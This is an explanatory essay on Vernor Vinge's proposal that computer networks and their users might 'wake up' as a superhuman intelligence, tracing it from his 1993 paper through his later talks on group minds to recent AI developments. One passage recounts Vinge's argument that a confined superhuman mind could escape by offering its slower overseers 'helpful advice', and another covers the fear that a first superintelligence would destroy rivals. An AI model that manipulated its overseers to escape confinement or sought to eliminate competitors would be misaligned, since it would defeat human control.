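# Vernor Vinge's idea that computer networks and their users could "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence

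## What Vinge proposed in 1993

In 1993 Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, suggested that large computer networks, together with the people who use them, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. This was one of four ways he thought technology could produce minds greater than human ones. He made the suggestion in a single sentence of his paper, and most of what he said in its favor comes later, in a list of research projects. He left some basic points about it unsettled.

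Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 and then, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, retired to write full-time. He wrote of a coming "singularity" in a January 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, comparing the transition to the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole in a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He gave a fuller statement ten years later at VISION-21, a symposium on far-off and speculative technology that NASA's Lewis Research Center held with the Ohio Aerospace Institute in Westlake, Ohio, on March 30 and 31, 1993. Vinge was one of four invited keynote speakers, each of whom had made major contributions in two different fields, according to the foreword to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993).

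In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge used "the Singularity" for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and people's existing models of the future stop working. They stop working because of a feedback loop in which superhuman minds speed up technical progress, which then produces even more capable minds in less time than before. Vinge took the core of this idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who had written of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In Vinge's view, fast technical change without superhuman intelligence would bring only a glut of riches and would not be the Singularity.

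He listed four routes to such minds:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users (the network route);
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The first three, he wrote, depend largely on better computer hardware, and he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years mainly because hardware was steadily improving. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In notes he added to the essay in 2003, which accompany the reprint *Technological Singularity* (2013), he still thought the range reasonable.

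### One entity or several

"Large computer networks (and their associated users)", Vinge wrote for the symposium, "may 'wake up' as a superhumanly intelligent entity." The singular "entity" suggests a single mind spread over all the networks. But in a slightly changed version of the paper, *Technological Singularity* (1993), published in the Winter 1993 issue of the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, the networks wake up as "superhumanly intelligent entities". The 2013 reprint also has the plural. The change may mean that Vinge had come to think of many minds, perhaps one for each network. It may equally be a grammatical correction, since "networks" is plural, and Vinge doesn't comment on it in his 2003 notes. The difference matters because a single worldwide mind would have no rivals and few outsiders, whereas several minds could compete or bargain with one another.

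On Vinge's network route, the users are part of the intelligence that wakes up. On the first route, people build a machine and remain separate from it, and on the third, each user becomes more intelligent individually. Participants at the symposium discussed how many people networks reached in 1993. NASA's notes of a workshop with Vinge record a worry that the Internet might divide society, because universities, government and industry were coming to depend on networks much faster than the general public. Vinge and another participant answered that the public's access and influence were growing, and cited the Cleveland Freenet, a community network open to anyone.

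Vinge never defined "wake up". He put it in quotation marks when he listed the routes, though not every time after that, and he used it of computers as well as networks. In a passage on how the Singularity might fail to happen, he imagined a world of very powerful hardware in which nothing ever "wakes up" and the intellectual runaway never starts. There the phrase seems to refer to a jump in capability. Elsewhere in the paper he wrote of "self-aware machines", which sounds more like consciousness. He did not call the network self-aware in 1993, but when he returned to the passage in 2003 he added the question "But would the result be self-aware?" He suggested that intelligence might need self-awareness only within a limited range of sizes. He was evidently willing to consider a superhuman intelligence, made of people and machines, that was not self-aware.

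The paper also describes a scenario that is easy to confuse with this one. Vinge wrote that if networking spread far enough into embedded systems (the small processors inside everyday devices), it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". This scenario does not involve people, and he later treated it as a separate route, which he called Digital Gaia.

### Why networks might get there first

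Vinge observed that most people who talk about superhuman intelligence have an AI project in mind. He contrasted this with intelligence amplification (IA), which means raising people's intellectual power through computers, interfaces and networks without building a separate artificial mind. IA includes both the network route and the interface route. He began with the modest claim that every improvement in people's ability to find information and pass it to others is, "in some sense", an increase over natural intelligence. He estimated that a person with a PhD and a good workstation, even without a network connection, could already get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

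Vinge argued that intelligence amplification (IA) is very likely an easier road to superhumanity than pure AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, he reasoned, so adding to a human mind should be easier than working out what human minds are and then building a machine that does everything they do. He offered two precedents from biology, though he called their support "conjectural". The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of "life" based on growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism, in which different organisms live together to the benefit of both, is a great driving force in evolution.

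This is a good argument that a network has the right components, since it has human-level intelligence at every terminal from the start, which no AI project had in 1993. The argument is weaker on how those components would combine into a superhuman intelligence. Evolution produced individual human minds, but it does not follow that getting a million of them to think together would be easy. Mutualism is therefore the more useful of the two precedents, because it at least involves separate organisms that come to work as a unit.

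Vinge conceded that the Singularity might never come if single neurons turned out to compute far more than most researchers believed, because the computers of the day might then fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. That would seriously weaken the case for the first route. It would much less clearly matter to a network whose human intelligence comes from humans, but Vinge did not distinguish the two cases. An objection he added in 2003 applies more directly to the network route. He wrote that even with enough raw hardware, people may be unable to organize the parts so that they behave in a superhuman way, and a network of people also has to organize its parts. Vinge was thinking of software, however, and he proposed a half-joking law that the best achievable effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. If that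 were right, each millionfold improvement in hardware would add only the same fixed amount to the effectiveness of software.

The original paper then lists projects that have special significance from the IA point of view. Some concern one person and one machine, such as joint work in art or human-computer teams at chess tournaments, and two concern groups.

The smaller of these is to use local area networks, which link the computers in one office or building, "to make human teams that really work", meaning teams more effective than their component members. Software for group work, or "groupware", was already a popular commercial product, but Vinge wanted developers to regard the group's activity as a "combination organism". He compared the task to inventing a new "Rules of Order", the procedure for running meetings. The software could keep a group focused on its subject better than an ordinary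 meeting does. It could also separate members' expertise from their egos, so that the expertise goes to the project, and make shared databases much easier to use than they are for a committee. He restricted all this to teams with a common task, because he thought that in a political setting the same automation would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules. That restriction is serious if the eventual aim is a network of everybody, because humanity at large is more like a political meeting than a project team.

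The larger project is the Internet itself, as "a combination human/machine tool". Vinge wrote that progress here was the fastest of anything on the list, and that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". His evidence was USENET, a worldwide system of text discussion groups older than the web. He thought that the computer systems of the day would "break under the weight of their own complexity" without the edge that the USENET "group mind" gave to the people who maintained them. An administrator could describe a baffling fault to thousands of colleagues, one of whom might have seen it before. This is a plausible account of how such people worked, but Vinge gave it as an opinion, without figures or cases. It also describes something like a very good help desk, where the group knew more than any member did but each answer still came from a person who understood the problem.

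Vinge's own bibliography contains a small example of the method. He could not find where Good had proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule" (treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you), so he included a request for help, adding that the net had so far pointed him to a number of related items. None of them was the source, and he still had not found it ten years later.

For the large-scale picture, Vinge returned to Margulis, whose *Microcosmos* (1986), written with Dorion Sagan, offered a vision of the biosphere as a data processor. As connections, bandwidth, archives and computers all improved, he wrote, the Internet was repeating that vision "at a million times greater speed and with millions of humanly intelligent agents (ourselves)". He did not explain how a biosphere processes data, but a remark he made in the symposium's closing panel probably shows what he had in mind. According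 to NASA's transcript, Vinge pointed out that bacteria can exchange genetic material, so that bacteria as a whole have more in common than animals do, and what gets copied is the shared information and the shared success. On this view, a useful solution that appears in one place can spread to the rest, and the whole adapts without central direction. Vinge likewise took the "very anarchy" of the Internet's growth as evidence of its potential. The comparison makes it easier to believe that a vast number of loosely connected agents can solve problems, but it gives little support to the claim that they would wake up, unless one also believes that bacteria have done so.

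### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence while discussing whether people could safely lock up a superhuman machine. Imagine, he wrote, that you are shut in your house with only limited contact with your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Given years of your own time, you would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. At that ratio, a year of your thinking takes about half a minute of their time. He called this form of superintelligence, a human-like mind that merely runs faster, "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be a mind better in kind. He found it hard to say what that would be like, but used a dog's mind running at very high speed to illustrate the difference. He asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would "add up to any human insight", and expected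 that it would not. He added that if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first and then ran it fast, "we might see something different".

Vinge did not apply the distinction to networks, and a network of ordinary people fits it awkwardly. Nobody in the network thinks any faster, but many people working at once can do in a day what would take one person years, at least when the work divides into pieces. This resembles a gain in speed, which would put the network near the weak kind. But if a thousand years of one dog's thought yields no human insight, a thousand dogs thinking for a year would hardly do better. By the same reasoning, a billion people might produce an enormous amount of human thought but no superhuman thought.

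Vinge's parenthesis about rewiring suggests a way around this problem, since connecting minds closely enough might change what they can think, as well as how much. He had explored this idea in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). SF Encyclopedia describes its Tines as doglike pack animals, "more gestalt than Hive Mind"; each pack makes up one person. The paper also implies that a mind made of parts could be strongly superhuman. In it, Vinge supposed that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a "Society of Mind", AI researcher Marvin Minsky's phrase for a mind composed of many simpler agents, and that some of its components would be very competent.

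The connections are the harder requirement. Vinge wrote that strongly superhuman entities would be able to communicate at many different bandwidths, some far higher than those of speech or writing. They could copy and merge pieces of ego, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He thought there might be rules for telling self from others "on the basis of bandwidth of connection", which is the nearest he came in 1993 to a test for whether a network is one mind or many. USENET fails this test because its users communicated by typing and reading messages. By Vinge's criteria, people at keyboards could reach weak superhumanity at most, and anything stronger would require the closer human-computer links of the interface route. He wrote that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but that the problem became "vastly more intractable" if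 the link had to add to the brain's existing pathways. The best he could suggest was to give animal embryos a connection while their brains were still forming.

### Doubts about safety

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA), which keeps people inside the superhuman mind, would yield "some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity". After going through the proposals, he was sure only that people should consider them and that they might give humanity more options.

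He had two objections to amplifying individuals. First, an informal reviewer of the paper had pointed out to him that IA for individual humans "creates a rather sinister elite". Second, humans carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them see competition as deadly, so a creature built from scratch might turn out "much more benign" than one with a kernel of "fang and talon". His case for IA was that building on human minds is easier because they have already evolved, but building on them also means inheriting that baggage.

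Vinge did not find the network route reassuring either, though it seems to escape the first objection, since there is no elite if everyone wakes together. Even the "egalitarian view of an Internet that wakes up along with all mankind", he wrote, "can be viewed as a nightmare", and he cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers* (1987). In the novel, a planet-wide computer hookup has turned almost everyone on Earth into a single colony mind called the Comprise, which Kirkus Reviews (1987) described as "vastly intelligent but error-prone" and dangerously expansionist. A colony of rebels holds out in a barren region, and the rest of humanity lives elsewhere in the solar system. EBSCO's *Vacuum Flowers by Michael Swanwick* describes the heroes' weapon as a drug that gives members of the Comprise separate identities again, after which they stop working as part of the whole.

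A novel is not evidence that this would happen, but it makes clear what Vinge feared. The Comprise is a success by the standard of his four routes, since a network has woken up with its users inside it and is cleverer than they were. But hardly any separate people are left on Earth to benefit. Vinge's argument about confining a superhuman machine was already pessimistic, and it doesn't help here because it assumes that someone is still outside the machine to confine it.

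The proposal is milder in the magazine version, which keeps Margulis and the "combination organism" but omits the USENET example, the remark that the Internet might bring on the Singularity before anything else, and the sentence about the nightmare. *Vacuum Flowers* is still in the list of sources, but the text doesn't explain why.

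## Vinge's later account of group minds and how it has held up

In 1993 Vinge gave the network route one sentence and a few suggested projects. By 2012 he was calling it the path to superhuman intelligence that was "most obviously a big win" and thought it had a good chance of arriving first. He was impressed by the success of volunteers working together online. Those successes were real, but AI has since taken over some of the work he had in mind.

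### From creativity machine to group mind

Vinge took some time to settle on what the network route included. In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) asked what would happen if "the internet itself attains unquestioned life and intelligence", which leaves out the users. A year later, in *2020 Computing*, written for the journal *Nature*, Vinge (2006) included them again. He described a "creativity machine" made up of a few hundred million computers, the system connecting them, and some millions of people using both. He said that it had already changed science, mostly by helping researchers collaborate. This is a modest claim, and his definition doesn't require the machine to have a mind of its own.

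Vinge then distinguished a version of the idea that includes people from one that doesn't. In a 2008 essay for *The Singularity*, an *IEEE Spectrum* special report by Zorpette, Horgan and others, he described an Internet Scenario, in which humanity and its networks, computers and databases become "sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being". In the Digital Gaia Scenario, the network of embedded microprocessors reaches that point by itself. The interviewer in Education Futures' *The singularity and schools* combined the two scenarios, reporting that Vinge foresaw "a digital Gaia of networks plus people", although the two are distinct in the answer that follows.

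In Digital Gaia, devices would be able to identify and locate themselves and communicate with nearby devices, making software part of everyday objects. Vinge (2012), in *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, joked that such a world would have "all the firm respectable stability that we currently associate with financial markets". He said this possibility scared him most, and that he had no idea what to do about it.

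The 2008 wording also changes the test from whether a network "wakes up" to whether it is effective enough for people to consider it superhuman. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that the Singularity might happen without anyone noticing. Vinge candidly replied that the Internet Scenario was the one most likely to leave room for argument about whether it had happened, which makes the forecast very hard to refute. Vinge himself gave the best reason for suspicion in an interview with Marshall, *time will tell*, where he said that growing talk of an "Invisible Singularity" would probably be a defensive move by enthusiasts when no Singularity had come.

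When the interviewer in Reason's *Superhuman Imagination* raised the idea that consciousness would emerge from more processing power and bigger networks, Vinge answered that it would probably take a great deal of human genius to "connect the parts". He regarded the Internet of the time as a test bed for coordinating people, databases and computers. Vinge (2011) told a meeting of librarians that the world's most focused hobbyists on almost any topic were now "just down the hall".

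In a 2012 talk at Singularity University, a training organization in California, Vinge called all this "group minds". Brad Templeton, who hosted the talk, explained in *Vernor Vinge on Group Minds* that Vinge meant technologies that let ordinary people solve problems together at a speed and scale not seen before, not literal shared minds like those of the Tines in his novels. In remarks transcribed by Perry (2013) in *Vernor Vinge on Technological Unemployment*, Vinge reserved the phrase "real group minds" for people with connections "at the mind level". The size of such a mind would vary with the bandwidth and the problem, so a superintelligence might exist for a few minutes and then separate into individuals. He called this "dreaming". Wikipedia is a group mind only in the ordinary, present-day sense, and its success is little evidence about "real group minds".

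### The classification applied to Wikipedia

In 2012 Vinge proposed classifying group minds as if they were new kinds of animals. In an earlier talk on technology and populism, Vinge (2010) had sketched this "new zoology" and said that a group's official purpose was perhaps its least important attribute. In 2012 he added a group's origin to the classification and gave goals more prominence. The table applies his main headings to Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers write.

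| Heading | What Vinge wanted to know | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Does it form from the top down or the bottom up? | Both: two founders launched it in 2001, but volunteers wrote the articles and most of the rules |
| Goal | Is the focus narrow or broad? | One narrow task, an encyclopedia, covering almost every subject |
| Size | How many members are there, from two to seven billion, and who are they? | A huge readership and a far smaller core of regular editors |
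| Agility | How fast can it respond, and how fast can it change its goals and policies? | Corrections can take seconds; changes of policy can take months of discussion |
| Governance | Is it emergent, democratic, commercial, under one charismatic leader, secret, or a puppet of another group? | Mostly emergent and democratic, with a nonprofit foundation running the servers |
| Malignancy | Does it harass, steal or kill? | Not as a group, though individual editors sometimes harass one another |
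| Weaknesses | Is it open to legal or physical attack, hijacking, infiltration or misinformation? | All of these to some degree, especially infiltration and misinformation |

The table is useful for describing an organization, but none of its headings measures intelligence. Filling it in for Wikipedia doesn't show whether Wikipedia is cleverer than its best editors, or whether it can solve any problem that they can't. An encyclopedia is valuable, but it is a poor test of superhuman thought because it collects what people already know.

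The list of weaknesses has held up better. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, published an assessment concluding that a group of administrators had controlled the Croatian-language edition from at least 2011 to 2020 and had slanted articles toward a nationalist view of history. In Vinge's terms this was a hijacking, and it also resembles, on a small scale, the danger that worried him most about group minds.

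That danger was a nationalistic group mind in a large country. Vinge thought governments might encourage one by walling off part of the network, and that it could then take control of those governments' policies. He contrasted it with a "broad populism" that would include a wide range of humanity. This was a considerable change from 1993, when he wanted to keep his team software out of politics. His reason was that people who take part constructively in networks are rewarded at once, with solved problems and answered questions, and that networks create shared interests between groups that otherwise dislike each other. Both effects are real, but people can also be rewarded at once for attacking their opponents, and Vinge gave no reason to expect the constructive rewards to be stronger.

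He did consider deliberate attackers. He described technology as a race between Makers and Breakers, and wrote that although the Breakers may be few, "it's always easier to break things than to make things". Ten years earlier he would have expected them to cripple something like Wikipedia. Its survival encouraged him, though he called it "still a story in progress". I suspect the example is less general than he hoped. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of an article, so an editor can undo vandalism with less effort than it took to commit. Most things outside software, such as power stations, can't be restored so easily.

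### The first-mover argument

In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, a talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit, Vinge took up the fear that the first superhuman intelligence would destroy its potential competitors. He thought that the danger depended on who came first, and he argued for a reassuring candidate:

1. Seven billion human-level minds already exist. Vinge called them an "installed base" of machines that can pass the Turing test, meaning that they can converse like a human.
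2. Networks, databases and software can combine these minds. Hundreds of millions of people already take part, and the result "trumps all human intellectual institutions of the past".
3. There is therefore a good chance that humans plus the Internet will be the first superhuman intelligence.
4. Because this first mover would be "profoundly human", it would be well placed to guide the other routes safely.

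The installed base was a strong point in 2012, when no computer came close to general human ability. The step to a superhuman intelligence is weaker, because an institution can outdo every earlier one and still fall well short of superhuman intelligence, as the first big libraries presumably did.

The claim about safety is weaker still. Vinge acknowledged in the talk that first movers in biology had done "terrible things" to their potential competitors, and in his interview with Marshall he mentioned the suspicion that modern humans were among those first movers. In notes for a July 2010 talk, Vinge (2010) called humans "naturally bloody-minded". Being human therefore does not guarantee good behavior. When an audience member at the summit asked how the crowd would reduce the risks of the other routes in practice, Vinge said he was tempted to opt out of answering. He then suggested that a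 group mind could examine more possibilities and more remedies than anyone else. This is reasonable, but it is a hope about what the group would find.

He also admitted that the advantage was temporary. "When it comes to cognition, biology doesn't have legs", he told the summit, and in the 2010 notes he wrote that the human side could never exceed a few billion people, while the machine side had "a lot more headroom". His argument therefore requires the network to become superhuman before machines overtake its human members, and to keep its lead long enough to be useful. Vinge told Marshall that the network route looked like a "plausible soft takeoff", a transition lasting years. He took seriously the possibility that AI would bring a much faster one. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes him imagining an experiment that transforms the world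 within hours. If AI could develop that fast, the slower network route would need a long head start. He came closest to giving a figure in the Group Minds talk, where he expected paid work in group minds to remain sustainable employment for fifteen or twenty years, until about 2027 to 2032.

### Foldit, Galaxy Zoo and the 100 hours

At the summit, Vinge offered two kinds of evidence, both from crowdsourcing. One was Foldit, an online game that researchers at the University of Washington released in 2008. Players pull and twist a protein chain, and the game gives higher scores to shapes with lower estimated energy, which are more likely to be the protein's natural shape. Players can form teams and build on one another's solutions.

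Foldit's best-known success concerned an enzyme from a monkey virus whose structure scientists had failed to solve for more than a decade. *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game players* (Khatib et al., 2011) reported that players produced a good enough model within three weeks. One member of a team improved a poor starting model, a second improved that version, and a third refined it further. The group reached a result that its members had not reached separately. But Vinge stressed that Foldit involved relatively few people, and that the network helped partly by identifying those with an extraordinary eye for how proteins fold. In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of most proteins in a blind test with an accuracy close to that of laboratory methods, and machines largely took over Foldit's original task.

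Vinge's other kind of example was pattern recognition in very large data sets. He said that a project expected to take about a year had finished 100 hours after opening to the public. He didn't name it, but he mentioned astronomers, so he probably meant Galaxy Zoo, which opened in July 2007. It showed volunteers photographs of nearly 900,000 galaxies and asked simple questions, such as whether a galaxy was spiral or elliptical. Many people classified each galaxy independently, and the astronomers combined their votes.

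Within a day of the launch, the site was receiving almost 70,000 classifications an hour. At that rate, 100 hours would yield 7 million, or about eight for each galaxy. Vinge's figure is therefore plausible for a first pass through the data, but not for the whole project. The astronomers wanted many more votes per galaxy to measure agreement, and they collected more than 40 million over the following months. Vinge had called this kind of speed weak superhumanity. A few experts could have done the same work more slowly, and the volunteers did not need to exchange ideas.

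### People and computers in teams

Chess provided a clearer test of Vinge's 1993 proposals. He had suggested allowing human-computer teams in tournaments, and by 2012 he could say that this had "come to pass". In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers, beating teams that included grandmasters. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that a good process for working with the machine could matter more than the strength of either the player or the computer.

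That was good evidence for intelligence amplification (IA) at the time, but it has not lasted. The partnership was superhuman for some years. Chess programs have since become superhuman on their own, and so much stronger that a human partner now has little to add. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, nearly every game is a draw.

Research on other tasks points the same way. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, but when the AI was better, adding people tended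 to make the result worse, for instance because they overruled good advice. Tasks that involved creating something went better than decisions, though few of the experiments tested creative tasks.

These experiments mostly paired individuals with AI systems much weaker than today's, so they do not directly test a network of millions. But they are relevant to Vinge's assumption that humans working with machines will keep outperforming machines alone, which seems to hold mainly while the humans are the stronger partner.

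### Mathematics and decompilation in late 2026

Vinge told Marshall that success through intelligence amplification (IA) might feel like waking up one morning with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was now as obvious to you as household accounts had been a few weeks before. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, has since found a proof of the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, using the company's AI model, Claude. He announced it on November 20, 2026.

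It was not obvious to Alpöge. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his announcement, in which he wrote that he had guided the work to the right starting situation and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He released the proof before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics, as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he ran four separate machine checks and found no errors, so people could be certain that the theorem was true well before they could follow why. His guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still took the central inequality from the Lean version without proving it.

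Alpöge's guidance makes this partly a case of an amplified human. The network also contributed. The timeline in the announcement begins with a result that another company, OpenAI, published on October 6, and the proof draws on a large body of published mathematics. But mathematicians have always built on one another's results, and the steps that astonished Alpöge came from Claude, so the case fits Vinge's AI route best. Metaculus, a website that acts as a group mind by pooling many people's forecasts, got the date wrong. Its forecast for a proof was around 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026.

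The closure of decomp.dev shows AI affecting a volunteer network more directly. Decompilation means reconstructing readable source code from a finished program, here a video game. According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, the site started in 2024 and tracked many such projects with progress bars that helped motivate contributors. In October 2026 its creator announced that the public index would close.

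Reports differ on why the site closed. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, attributed the closure to AI making a "brutally difficult" task too easy. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) stressed "bad actors" abusing the open-source projects, and GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* blamed a wave of low-effort AI work. These explanations are compatible, since people can flood a task with careless work only once it has become easy. The site's creator complained that misuse of the projects, particularly with AI, had broken their community side. McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, reported that some other decompilation communities had given up altogether.

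In Vinge's classification, decomp.dev served a narrow, bottom-up group mind of volunteers. His list of weaknesses includes hijacking and infiltration, but not members no longer seeing any point in taking part. He expected automation to leave "bright little sparks" of human insight between long stretches of work that machines could do, and networks to direct people to the sparks. In decompilation, a hobbyist with an AI model can now do much of what once needed a team. That hobbyist is an amplified human in Vinge's sense, but the model amplifies them by replacing the other members of the network.

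## Whether a network or an organization can be superintelligent

A network of ordinary people doesn't fit well into either of Vinge's two kinds of superhumanity, weak and strong. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put such systems in a separate category, collective superintelligence. He defined it as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. His other two categories are speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human intellect can do but much faster, and quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively. Speed superintelligence is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity, and quality superintelligence is close to his strong superhumanity.

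Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to outperform "any current cognitive system". That includes today's companies, governments and scientific communities, so none of them can qualify merely by outdoing individuals. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* points out that he reserved the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than existing human groups. The system must also excel across many general domains, which excludes an organization that is unbeatable in only one.

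He did think that a network might become superintelligent, and regarded the Internet as a whole as a candidate. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book, the improvements he had in mind were better communication channels, better-aligned incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures and better ways of combining what different people know. Societies have made such improvements since the invention of writing. These improvements clearly help, but it is hard to say how much further they could go.

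### Problems that split into parts

Groups gain most on problems that people can divide up and work on at the same time. For example, the engineer designing an airliner's wing needs to know the weight of the engine but not how the turbine blades are made. One person can therefore understand each part, and the engineers can make the parts fit together by sharing a short list of numbers. Groups gain less on a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, because the extra people mostly have to wait.

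Dividing work among a group also has drawbacks, according to *Superintelligence 5*, the guide to Bostrom's next chapter. The members have to communicate, and the group can't make any one member think faster. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact online ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide infers that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective could, at least as well. It allows a possible exception because groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

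Bostrom illustrated the effect of population size with an imaginary planet, MegaEarth, which has Earth's communication technology and a million times its population. If a genius like Newton or Einstein appears once in every ten billion people, about 700,000 of them would be alive there at the same time. He thought such a civilization would be a loosely integrated collective superintelligence.

A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* objected that genius doesn't scale like this. The reader estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much, so total output hardly changed. The reader blamed organization, because scientists can read and absorb only a small part of what others produce. Other readers replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries.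 One, who worked on graphene, said that a simple experiment had won a Nobel Prize but later experiments in the field had become extremely difficult.

The estimate is doubtful because it relies on lists of important advances, and people who compile such lists may give every period similar space. But the choice between the explanations matters for the network route. Better networks could release an enormous amount of wasted talent if the bottleneck is attention, but would help much less if the remaining problems are just harder.

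### What voting can and cannot do

The simplest way to combine many minds is to let them vote. Suppose that 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The probability that exactly *k* of them are right is C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101−*k*), where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 101 people. Adding this up from *k* = 51 to *k* = 101 gives the probability that the majority is right, about 98%. With 11 voters it would be about 75%. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785.

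The benefit of adding voters depends on their errors being independent. If all 101 people make the same errors, the majority is still right only 60% of the time. Real groups fall somewhere between independent and identical errors. If a mistaken source misleads everybody on one question in ten, no number of voters can raise the group's accuracy above 90%. A computer network makes votes easy to collect, but it also lets voters read the same sources and one another's opinions, which can make their errors less independent. Adding voters also makes the group less accurate when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each is right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

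Voting also works only if somebody has proposed the right answer. According to AISafety.info, ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity for the first time would probably fail where Einstein succeeded, though nobody can test this. If each physicist has a one in ten thousand chance of hitting on the crucial idea, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them does. But if none of them could ever have it, adding more physicists of the same kind doesn't help.

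A physicist who happens to have a good idea still has only one vote in ten thousand, so the group benefits only if the others can recognize an idea they couldn't have produced themselves. That was easy for the USENET administrators Vinge admired, who could try a suggested repair and see whether the machine worked. It is much harder with a new theory of physics, which may look wrong to most experts for years.

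### The claim that superintelligences already exist

Several writers argue that superhuman intelligences have been around for a long time. They differ quite a lot in what they claim.

In *Emergences*, the computer scientist Danny Hillis (2019) offered corporations and nation states as examples of superintelligence. He described them as hybrids of people and technology, "superpowerful" in some respects, much weaker than a person in others, and probably not conscious. They develop goals that don't quite match those of their founders, shareholders, employees or customers. His best evidence of superhuman ability is lobbying, because a corporation can follow the details of bills going through Congress in a way no individual could. He added that information technology has made corporations more tightly coordinated, partly because employees can't ignore a foolish policy once it is built into the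 software.

Hillis also argued that no individual can control these entities. He cited Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety, which he stated as the rule that a controller needs as many possible states as the thing it controls. This may explain why chief executives and heads of state feel frustrated. But being uncontrollable is little evidence of intelligence, because the weather also has far too many states for anyone to control and nobody considers it intelligent.

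The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who took part in the same discussion, suggested that a band of foragers might already count as a superintelligence compared with one of its members. She also questioned how badly the goals of large organizations conflict with those of people, since people became healthier and safer on average as industrial corporations and states grew. Hillis answered that the issue was the balance of power, which technology might be shifting toward corporations.

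In Boucher's summary, the novelist Charles Stross makes the narrower claim that corporations are already slow-motion AIs. This compares corporations with AI, and "slow-motion" rules out superintelligence based on speed. The economist Robin Hanson goes further in Overcoming Bias' *How Group Minds Differ*, where he calls the groups people already form "super-intelligences" because he considers them in many ways more capable than individual minds.

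Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, makes the broadest claim. The abstract of his Berkman Klein Center talk, *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* (2025), calls religions, corporations, markets and democracies "the real superintelligences". He wants people, machines and the environment to together form a "collectively self-aware global superintelligence", which is close to Vinge's network route. However, the abstract gives no test of superintelligence, and it groups together very different things, such as corporations, whose managers can adopt a plan, and markets, which have prices but nobody in charge.

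Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, begin with similar examples but do not call them superintelligent. They group large AI models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies as technologies that let people use information others have accumulated. A market price, for instance, condenses a huge amount of detail about production into one number, so a buyer doesn't need to know why copper has become scarce. The price omits most of the detail but is good enough to coordinate millions of strangers.

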